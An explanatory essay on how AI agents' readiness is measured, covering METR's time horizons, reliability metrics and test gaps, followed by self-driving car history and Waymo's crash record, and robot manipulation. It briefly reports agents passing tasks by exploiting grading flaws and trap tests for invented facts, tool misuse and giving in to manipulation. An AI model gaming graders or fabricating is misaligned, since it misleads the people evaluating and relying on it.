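An agent's success rate depends on how long its tasks are, so a laboratory test is more informative if it covers many lengths. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built its best-known measure on this idea. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

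### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with a set of tasks that a program can grade as passed or failed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person about a second and the hardest more than 20 hours.

METR then hires professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. According to emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, it pays them extra for speed or success and counts them as failing if they don't finish within eight hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.

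Next, each agent attempts every task, typically six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent passed by exploiting a flaw in the grading, and rescore them if necessary. METR then fits a curve to the results. On this curve, the agent's chance of completing a task that takes people time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon if β is 1 but only about a tenth if β is 0.6. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how much work a user could give them.

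When an AI agent succeeds on half of two-hour tasks, its failures fall partly on the same tasks each time and partly at random, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks were in the first third could have relied on it more than the average suggests. But six successes in six attempts are weak evidence of dependability, since they are consistent with a failure rate as high as 39%.

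### The figures for 2026

In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts that horizon at 12 hours and the model's 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes. In May, METR put the 80% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. It also began to warn that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it uses.

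METR's test set has too few hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had human completion times for just five of those. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the set as "nearly saturated". In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who made the biological anchors forecast and now works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon.

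The shape of the fitted curve also means that better results can lower the headline figure, the 50% horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve stays above 50% for longer tasks, where there is little data to correct it. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public reduced the 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a few tasks on which Opus 4.6 did unusually well.

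*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is presumably the task length at 50% success, METR's usual headline measure, so the length at 80% success would be considerably shorter.

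The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their level. The pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The choice of tasks affects the growth rate more than errors in these times do. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

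A steady doubling time need not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026) refitted the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with each doubling of human time. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

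### Ord's half-life model

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. To measure one, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A user who needs 99% reliability has to extrapolate. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to do this in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with the task's length measured by how long a person would need.

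If this constant hazard is λ per minute, the agent's chance of working for t minutes without failing is e^(−λt). Radioactive decay follows the same formula, so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, ln 2/λ. The agent has a success rate of p on tasks of length −ln p/λ, so its horizon at p is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln p/ln 0.5. The table shows the resulting horizons for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

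| Success rate required | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 hours |
| 80% | 0.32 | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 8.7 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.0014 | 52 seconds |

If horizons double every seven months, as they did from 2019 to 2025, the model also implies that agents will succeed at tasks of any given length 99% of the time about four years after they succeed 50% of the time. Each further nine (99.9%, then 99.99%) takes about two more years. With a doubling time of 131 days, the first gap is a little over two years, and each further nine adds about 14 months.

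The model fitted METR's early data quite well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, compared with the model's prediction of 0.32. Ord judged that, across six agents, the exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. The model did not fit the human results, however. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks, so the model would predict a success rate of about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%.

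The constant-hazard model is a much worse fit for Opus 4.6. With a half-life of 12 hours, it implies an 80% horizon of 3.9 hours, more than three times METR's estimate. Part of the discrepancy comes from the curve METR used, but a gap remains under the alternative that best predicted held-out results among those METR tried. That curve gives a 50% horizon of roughly 8.4 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 1.6 hours, while a constant hazard would imply 2.7 hours at 80%.

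The disagreement at an 80% success rate becomes much larger at 99%. For Opus 4.6, the half-life model implies a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes, while extending METR's curve gives about 20 seconds. Nobody has measured which estimate is closer, so neither is a sound basis for deciding what to delegate.

Ord has since abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) quotes Ord's newer view that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, e^(−(t/s)^κ), in which κ = 1 means a constant hazard rate and a lower κ means a falling one. Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

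But a curve of this shape doesn't show that agents become less likely to fail as they work. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of its tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 73% on one-hour tasks, 35% on ten-hour tasks and 25% on twenty-hour tasks. The average falls slowly between 10 and 20 hours because nearly all the remaining successes are on the easier kind of task. This looks like a declining hazard, even though the hazard is constant within every task. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, and Zhao proves that curves like METR's and Hamilton's, however precise, cannot even rule out a hazard that rises during a task when the fitted hazard falls.

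Repeated attempts at the same task give some evidence that an agent's hazard, its chance of failing in each minute, rises as a task goes on. If each task has a constant hazard, requiring four successes in a row multiplies that hazard by four, so the 50% horizon should shrink to a quarter. This holds even if tasks differ in difficulty, provided longer ones are not harder per minute. In METR's data the horizon shrank by a factor of only about 2.3 or 2.4, according to an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites. So either agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, or longer tasks are harder from the first minute.

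Zhao's own experiments make the second explanation plausible. In four experiments on two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. A forecaster therefore can't predict an agent's success on long tasks just by multiplying its success rates on short ones, as in a simple calculation of compounding errors.

### Reliability as a separate measurement

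Time horizons are based only on whether an agent passes or fails each task. Rabanser and colleagues, who found that reliability improved much less than accuracy over two years of new models, also measured how agents behave while working on a task. They took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and defined twelve metrics for them.

- Consistency covers whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of time and money.
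- Robustness is the share of its accuracy that an agent keeps when tools time out, data fields arrive in a different order or the user rephrases the request.
- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results, which helps users decide when to check its work.
- Safety combines how often the agent breaks rules, such as a ban on deleting data, with how much harm it does when it breaks them.

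The leading developers' models had similar reliability scores on the two sets of agent tasks, so the lack of progress was not limited to one company. Consistency and predictability needed the most improvement.

The scoring may explain some of the slow progress. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of an agent's results on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that improves from never completing a task to completing it half the time therefore drops from 1 to 0. As models begin to manage harder tasks, this holds down their consistency scores even if they become more dependable on easier ones. The study is therefore only weak evidence that agents stayed equally unreliable at any particular job.

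### Changing the context instead of the model

An agent's reliability also depends on its context, meaning the instructions, documents, tool descriptions and safeguards that developers give it. Bousetouane's *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (July 2026) tested how much this matters, using agents at three levels of capability, in healthcare and finance, under two context conditions. The 12 combinations were tested over 10,000 conversational turns. The tests included traps to find out whether agents would invent facts, misuse tools or give in to manipulation.

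With engineered context, the defect rate of mid-level agents fell from 49.8% to 0.5%, about a hundredfold reduction at the same level of capability. More capable agents also behaved better, but capability alone did not determine whether they were ready. A forecaster who follows only new model releases could therefore miss a large improvement in what companies can deploy. A defect rate of 0.5% per turn would still leave almost a 10% chance of at least one defect in a 20-turn conversation, if defects were independent.

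Bousetouane also combines evidence about behaviour, context, legal compliance and management controls into a single readiness index. The index is a geometric mean, so one weak area lowers it sharply. An agent that scores 90 in three areas and 10 in the fourth gets 52, whereas an ordinary average would give it 70. Some failures, such as a serious safety breach or missing compliance evidence, block a favourable verdict regardless of the other scores.

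The test resembled real use in some ways, since the agents had tools, held multi-turn conversations and worked under rules like those of hospitals and banks. But customer requests are not typically traps, so the 49.8% defect rate probably overstates how often a poorly prepared agent would fail on an ordinary day. The 0.5% rate may be too low, because Bousetouane works at ProofAgent.ai, the company behind the test software, and because developers can prepare a context for expected kinds of trap much more easily than for outdated records or a customer who leaves out an important fact. The study is good evidence that context can matter a great deal, but neither percentage is a safe estimate for a hospital or a bank.

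### Why tests can flatter agents

Each of METR's tasks is self-contained and has a clear goal that a program can check, whereas most paid work involves other people and aims that are hard to score. METR reports that agents did worse on its messier tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks in the November update that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

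The human completion times also make agents look more capable than they are. METR's testers come to each task with little background, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knows the project might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner, so an agent with a two-hour horizon cannot necessarily replace two hours of that person's work.

Automatic grading leaves out much of what makes work usable. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, gives agents real problems from open-source software projects and counts a solution as correct if it passes the project's tests. METR compared this method with the judgement of people who maintain such projects. The maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed, either for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). At that rate, maintainers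 would accept only 30% of the solutions from an agent that scores 60% on the tests.

Rejections by maintainers could greatly reduce time horizons. If maintainers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, an agent's success rate could never exceed 50%, so it would have no 80% horizon. They probably reject less on very short tasks, where there is less to get wrong. METR also found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

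Rejected work can still be useful. Maintainers also reject code written by people, so a fair comparison needs the rejection rate for human contributors. Some rejected changes may need only a few minutes of tidying, and in ordinary use an agent could revise its code after a reviewer's comments. The maintainers' verdict is a closer measure of readiness than the automatic score, which is closer to measuring whether the agent can solve the technical problem.

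In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that the overall gap between tests and real work is very large. Naam compares time horizons at 80% success on METR's scale with figures OpenAI and Google have published for research tasks inside their companies. For the same models, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam had to extrapolate the METR-based horizons from another index of AI capability, and some of the tasks researchers gave their agents may have been impossible. But clean tasks and automatic grading would produce a gap in this direction.

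### Why tests can understate agents

Agents need software, often called a scaffold, that gives them tools and manages their work, and a poor one can make a model seem less capable than it is. When METR moved to a new system, it ran some models in both on the same tasks. GPT-4o's time horizon was 9.2 minutes in the old system and 6 in the new one, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. These differences are well within the margins of error, although GPT-4o's average score was significantly higher in the old system. METR tries out scaffolds on a separate set of practice tasks before the main test, so the scaffold could affect results more for testers who use whatever one they have.

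Test results also depend on how many tokens, or short pieces of text, a model is allowed to produce. Testers usually set a limit, and an agent that reaches it fails even if it was about to finish. METR sets a generous limit and checks afterwards that it was sufficient. A test with a lower limit might stop agents early, and its results would then reflect the limit as much as the model's ability.

Some results are too low because of how human task times are measured. METR calculates a task's length only from the people who succeeded, ignoring the time spent by those who failed. ErnestScribbler estimates that counting failed attempts would raise models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

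A faulty task can inflate agents' scores by letting them cheat, or lower their scores if a wrong answer key marks good work as a failure. In its January revision, METR removed 15 tasks and changed 53, mostly because the description was confusing, the scoring was wrong or agents could easily cheat. A few such tasks hardly affect a 50% horizon. But if 2% of the tasks in a test are impossible to pass, even a perfect agent scores only 98%, so the test cannot show that an agent has reached 99%.

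## Self-driving cars from first drives to paid fleets

Laboratory tests give only indirect evidence of how an AI system will perform in ordinary use. Self-driving cars have a public record of every stage from testing to public use. The first driverless service open to the public came 25 years after the first long autonomous drives.

In 1995, Ernst Dickmanns's team at the Bundeswehr University Munich took a Mercedes with cameras and onboard computers from Munich to Denmark and back, roughly 1,000 miles. The car drove itself for about 95% of the way, at times faster than 175 kilometres an hour. The same year, two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan. Its computer steered for 98.2% of the 2,849 miles, while the researchers controlled the accelerator and brake.

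The cars were further from finished than these percentages made them seem. Dickmanns's team had to take over about every 9 kilometres on average, and humans steered for 1.8% of the American trip, or about 50 miles. Both cars travelled mostly on highways, where there are few pedestrians and little crossing traffic. The drives demonstrated supervised driving, and a percentage of distance can't show what would have happened at the difficult moments without a supervisor.

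### From desert races to driverless rides

In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million to the team whose vehicle could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert with nobody on board. The best vehicle got a little over 7 miles. When DARPA held a second race in October 2005, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's won in just under seven hours. The first race had been a poor guide to what the technology could do 19 months later. In 2007 six vehicles finished a third race, which ran through mock city streets with other moving traffic on a closed air base.

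Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams and started its own project in 2009. The company's founders set a target of driving ten 100-mile routes on California roads, each without a person taking over. The engineers completed all ten by the autumn of 2010. They could retry a route after a failure, so this was evidence that the car could complete each route at least once, but not that it would do so every time.

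In October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a small Google car with no steering wheel or pedals. It was the first driverless trip on public roads for Google's self-driving car project. The project became Waymo a year later and opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020, five years after Mahan's ride.

### Promises and closures

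Many executives expected all this to happen sooner. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said in 2012 that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. If he meant cars without a driver, he was about three years too early. In 2016 Ford promised to have cars with no steering wheel in commercial ride-hailing by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, said the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Brooks keeps a chart of twenty such predictions from around 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his scoring none had come true.

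Promises like Ford's and Musk's were for mass-produced cars, a much larger goal than a taxi service in parts of a few cities. But most of the companies that tried to reach even the smaller goal failed. The essay *Self-driving cars aren’t nearly a solved problem* lists Uber, Lyft, Apple, Argo, Voyage and Drive.ai among those that gave up, ran out of money or sold their projects.

Cruise, owned by General Motors, came closest to succeeding. It was the first company to offer regular driverless rides in the centre of a major US city to anyone with its app. In 2023 it had 400 cars in San Francisco and 200 more in Texas and Arizona. That October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which dragged her about 20 feet. Brooks says Cruise was not entirely forthcoming about problems of this kind. Cruise stopped driverless operations within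 weeks of the accident, and General Motors closed the service in December 2024.

A driverless service open to the public is not proof of readiness. In mid-2023 Cruise and Waymo were both carrying passengers around San Francisco with nobody at the wheel, and an outsider had little basis for telling them apart. Crash reports gave a hint of a difference. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted crashes serious enough that a reasonable person would have reported them to the police. They found about 38 involving driverless Cruise cars in 2023 and 16 involving driverless Waymo cars, but Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to turn its count into a rate.

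### Waymo's growth and the state of the industry in late 2026

Waymo expanded slowly at first. Its cars drove 74,000 miles without a driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024, and the company did not reach a total of one million driverless miles until early 2023. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and suggests that at this rate they could reach a million by early 2026.

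They almost certainly did not. Hubbard puts California's busiest week in the spring of 2026 at about 330,000 rides. The state's record in September, about 357,000 rides a week, was 50% above the previous September but only 8% above the spring peak. California has more than half of Waymo's cars, so if the cars elsewhere were as busy, the company would have been giving roughly 600,000 rides a week nationally. The real figure is probably lower, because several of the services outside California were only months old.

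The number of metropolitan areas Waymo served grew faster. It started 2026 with five and had promised five more that year, but by September it had added nine, for a total of 14. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) gives Bloomberg's figures for each area, which add up to at least 3,800 cars and about 1,600 square miles. In late October the company added nearly 250 square miles across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Waymo usually opens service in a new city to people on a waiting list first. Opening it to everyone took from February to August in Dallas, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), and about six weeks in San Diego and Tampa.

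*Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* cites Waymo's small fleet as evidence against the company, questioning why it would hold back if its technology worked. In 2018 Waymo had deals for up to 82,000 cars from Jaguar and Chrysler, but in 2025 it had only about 2,000. This was reasonable evidence that something was holding Waymo back at the time, but weak evidence about later growth, since the fleet nearly doubled within about a year.

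Demand may now be one of the limits on the service. Waymo's California mileage rose 18% between the second and third quarters of 2026 while rides fell 3%, and nearly half of the miles were driven without a passenger. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have outgrown demand, that cars may have been preparing for new areas, or that the summer's pause in freeway driving left cars badly placed. The data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

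It is also unclear whether the service can pay for itself. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter and lost $2.05 billion. The division has other businesses, and some of Waymo's spending goes on expansion, so these figures don't show whether Waymo makes money in an established city like Phoenix.

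No other American company was close to this scale at the start of 2026. Amazon's Zoox was giving free rides to approved users in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco, in a vehicle without a steering wheel. Tesla had opened a service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat to step in if needed. That October, Musk said it would have 500 cars there by the end of December, but by November he had reduced this to about 60. Tesla began giving some rides without the employee in January 2026.

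Waymo's closest rivals were Chinese companies. Baidu reported that its Apollo Go service gave more than 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025, a level Waymo had reached six months earlier. Pony.ai and WeRide each had about a thousand robotaxis by early 2026.

### How Waymo's crash record compares with human drivers

Comparing driverless cars with human drivers is difficult mainly because companies and ordinary drivers report crashes differently. For years, US regulators required driverless car companies to report almost any contact, including scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to the police. Human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes, including about a third of the crashes that cause injuries. Comparing the raw counts would therefore make driverless cars look far more dangerous than they are.

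Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes, and gives more weight to the human record in the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues instead removed the minor crashes from the driverless record. They read reports of 736 crashes involving driverless or supervised test cars and judged which a reasonable person would have reported to the police. For human drivers, they used police records from the same urban areas. Both comparisons leave out freeways.

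| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Difference | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |

The rates differ by a factor of about 2.5 because the definitions differ, but the percentages are nearly the same, so Waymo's result is much less likely to depend on its choice of method. Without Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

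Teoh and colleagues' study is the better evidence because insurers fund the IIHS and Waymo does not, though it still relies on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. Counting all police-reportable crashes, with or without injuries, they found a rate 68% below that of human drivers (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 3% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven very little. The reduction in San Francisco may be smaller partly because the study compared cars working in dense streets with human drivers across the whole urban area.

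Waymo's cars rear-ended other cars 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than they did human-driven cars, but that difference could be due to chance.

Empty cars explain some of the gap in injuries, but probably only a small part. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, and 81% of the crashes with an empty Waymo damaged only property, compared with 55% when the car had people in it. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle also fell by 82%, and that its airbags inflate even when the car is empty.

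Another objection is that Waymo's cars are newer than the average car. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent models. Both human groups include drunk and distracted drivers. Excluding them might be a fairer test of the software, but nobody records how many miles sober and attentive people drive. The comparisons are suited to judging whether robotaxis make today's streets safer, but not whether they drive as well as a careful person.

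This evidence doesn't establish how often the cars would kill people. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. It does not give a separate result for deaths because it has too few miles. Teoh and colleagues found no deaths in 50 million miles, but human drivers would have been in only about one fatal crash over that distance. At that rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles, and a record of two would still be consistent with chance. Kalra and Paddock predicted this problem in their mileage calculation.

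Waymo also combines the results of all its software versions, and the five areas it covers have little snow. The findings don't apply to other companies, most of which publish too little mileage data for anyone to calculate a rate. There is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the city streets where they have driven, but not enough to show that robotaxis in general are safer than human drivers.

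### The San Francisco power cut and remote assistance

The San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 began in the late morning and had spread to large parts of the city by nightfall. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but their requests for human confirmation piled up, and cars waiting for replies blocked busy intersections. Waymo suspended the service, had the cars pull over and brought them back to its depots in groups.

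Each car could cross a dark signal, but the fleet failed because many cars needed the same few people at once. Engineers call this a correlated failure. On an ordinary day, cars need help at different times and for different reasons. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars in California about 73 times an hour on average. If the average were 70 an hour and the requests were independent, the hourly number would nearly always be between 45 and 95, so a team that could answer 120 would practically never fall behind. But if 1,000 cars met dark signals within the same hour and a quarter of them needed an answer, the team would get 250 extra requests, and every waiting car might block others.

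An average rate of assistance, however low, can't reveal this weakness. Neither can a crash record, because stationary cars seldom injure anyone. A conventional taxi fleet avoids the problem because every car has its own driver.

In a statement that Brooks quotes, Waymo said it had introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It planned to send cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. Brooks compares the confirmations to a debugging feature that Waymo should have dealt with before deploying so many cars. The plan should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check, so it needs its own evidence of safety. It would not help in a case that Brooks raises, where an earthquake also cuts off the mobile network.

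Remote help is otherwise much rarer than many people assumed. At the start of 2026 Brooks wrote that companies did not advertise how often it happened but that it was "believed to be every few miles". In the California data, it happened 4.9 times per 1,000 miles, or about once every 200 miles. This figure may be too low, because it counts stops and might leave out help given to moving cars. It also excludes help from people on the street, such as the gig workers Waymo pays around $20 to close a door a passenger left open.

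### What counts as self-driving

Brooks argues that the meaning of "self-driving car" has changed. When he made his first predictions in 2018, people meant a car that would take them wherever they asked with no further human control, and many expected to own one. Now they mean a taxi service with nobody in the driver's seat, limited to certain areas and backed by remote staff. He thinks the industry has not delivered what it promised.

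Brooks gives an example from outside his own house, where a delivery truck was unloading on a steep street. An empty Waymo tried three times to squeeze past a pallet sticking out from the back of the truck, and Brooks stood in its way each time. The car then turned round and left, and he infers that a person had told it where to go. He writes that any human driver would have understood the situation and turned round.

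Karpathy, who formerly led Tesla's self-driving work, has a similar view. In a 2025 interview he said that companies had not removed the person but had "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them", though he also said he knew nothing about the specifics of Waymo's system. The California figures don't fit the idea that people are constantly involved in the driving. If each request took five minutes, six people could handle the average load for the whole state.

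On the other side, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov says that "either you need a human driver behind the wheel, or you don't", and that everything else is nuance. On this view, a company that gives more than a million paid rides a month with no driver has self-driving cars. Waymo adds that an outside audit found its remote assistance consistent with industry practice. SAE International, the engineering body that defines levels of driving automation, distinguishes remote advice from remote driving. Under its definitions, a Level 4 car needs no human driver within set conditions and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere. Brooks thinks Waymo's service falls somewhat short of Level 4 because of the remote help, and he agrees that no company claims Level 5.

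These readings mostly concern different claims. Brooks is discussing demonstrated capability, and he is right that nobody has demonstrated a car that can go anywhere without human help. Dolgov's test concerns deployment readiness within an operating domain, and Waymo's safety record supports him there. Karpathy said in the same interview that by self-driving he usually means a world in which people no longer need a driving licence. That is wide use, which is still far off. Nobody in the dispute doubts that self-driving is physically possible.

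Whether a forecast about driverless cars was right can depend on what "driverless" means. In 2018 Brooks predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. He admits that Waymo's San Francisco service looks and feels like one, eight years early, but he does not fully count it because people help the cars remotely and the cars don't always stop where passengers ask. Someone who took "driverless" to mean that there was no driver in the car would say his prediction had failed.

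The two sides disagree about cost, which Brooks thinks depends mainly on how often people have to step in. In California, Waymo's cars needed remote help at the same rate per mile in the second and third quarters of 2026. But they drove more empty miles, so Waymo needed more help for each ride it sold.

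## Robots in demonstrations, factory trials and homes

Manipulation, the roboticists' term for work such as packing parts or loading a dishwasher, is much further from deployment than driving, although robots improved at it very quickly in 2026. A self-driving car mostly has to avoid touching things, while a robot doing this work has to touch them all day, and the results depend on properties that a camera can't easily measure, such as weight, stiffness and grip.

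### Why manipulation is hard to make dependable

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a model for controlling robots, in July 2026. According to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a humanoid using the model removed a light bulb in 92% of attempts but installed one in only 36%. The difference suggests how much touch matters, since a bulb comes out even if the robot turns it clumsily, but installing one requires lining up threads that a person can feel but not see. The same robot tied a rubbish bag in 44% of attempts.

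Objects also vary more than roads do, because traffic engineers build roads to common standards and nobody standardises the contents of a kitchen. A robot can also recognise an object and still hold it badly. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese article about a contest in simulation, describes a language model that correctly identified a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly and failed to lift it. When the testers added a hint about the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands.

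Physical mistakes are also harder to undo. An AI agent can often rerun a failed step in a program, but a robot can't restore a glass it has broken. Physical trials are slow, too. At one a minute, the roughly 3,000 flawless trials needed to show a 99.9% success rate would take 50 hours of robot time, plus the time someone spends putting the objects back.

Walking robots are also harder to shut down safely. Cutting the power usually makes a malfunctioning factory arm safe, but a biped needs power to stay upright, so switching it off can make it fall on the person the shutdown was meant to protect. The danger increases sharply with size, because a robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much and falls twice as far, so it lands with 16 times the energy.

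### Brooks on touch, and the shortage of data

Brooks predicted in 2025 that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He also predicted that walking humanoids would stay too unsafe to work close to people unless engineers developed new types of mechanical system.

He explained his reasoning about hands in a separate essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025). A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, but humanoid companies were training their robots mainly on video, which doesn't record touch. He argues that machine learning worked so well on speech, images and text partly because engineers already had good ways to capture and encode them. Engineers have no comparable tradition for touch. He describes an experiment in which a person lit a match in about seven seconds, then took about four times as long with numbed fingertips.

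But the person with numb fingers did light the match. The experiment suggests that losing touch makes a task slower and clumsier. That is a serious problem for readiness, but it doesn't prove that a robot without touch can't do the task.

Later results also count against the claim that robots need touch for delicate work. The roboticist Benjie Holson designed tasks to be too hard for the robots of the day, including inserting a key and spreading peanut butter. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he says that he "wildly underestimated" robots with cameras and simple grippers. Physical Intelligence, a company that trains general robot models, did both tasks without force sensing. Its staff steered a robot through each task by remote control, typically hundreds of times, and trained a model on the recordings.

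These demonstrations weaken Brooks's argument, because he gave the lack of touch data as a reason why robots would not learn such skills. His prediction could still prove correct, since it is about deployment and has nine years left to run.

A broader objection is that robots have too little training data of any kind. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a "100,000-year data gap" in *Science Robotics* in 2025. The figure is roughly how long a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. A training set of 15 trillion tokens contains about 11 trillion words, and someone reading 240 words a minute without sleep would take nearly 90,000 years to read it. Physical Intelligence trained its 2024 model, π0, on about 10,000 hours of robot data, or a little over one year.

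The time needed to close this gap depends almost entirely on how fast data collection grows. The robotics company Generalist reported in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of manipulation data, about 31 years' worth, and was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years. If the rate doubled every year, it would take about eleven years.

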